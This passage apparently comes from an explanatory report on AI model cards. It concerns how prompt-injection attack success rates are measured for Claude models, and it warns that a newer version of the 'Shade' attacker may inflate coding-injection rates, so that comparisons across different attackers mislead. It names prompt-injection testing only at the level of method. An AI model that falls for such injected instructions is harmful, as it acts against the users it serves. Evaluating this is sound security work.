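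Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. Its November card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If a card uses the newer version of Shade, as planned, its coding rates may look far worse than those in older cards, even if the model is more secure. Readers should compare models tested with the same attacker, and they shouldn't assume that a company that publishes no rate is doing better than a rival that published 57%.
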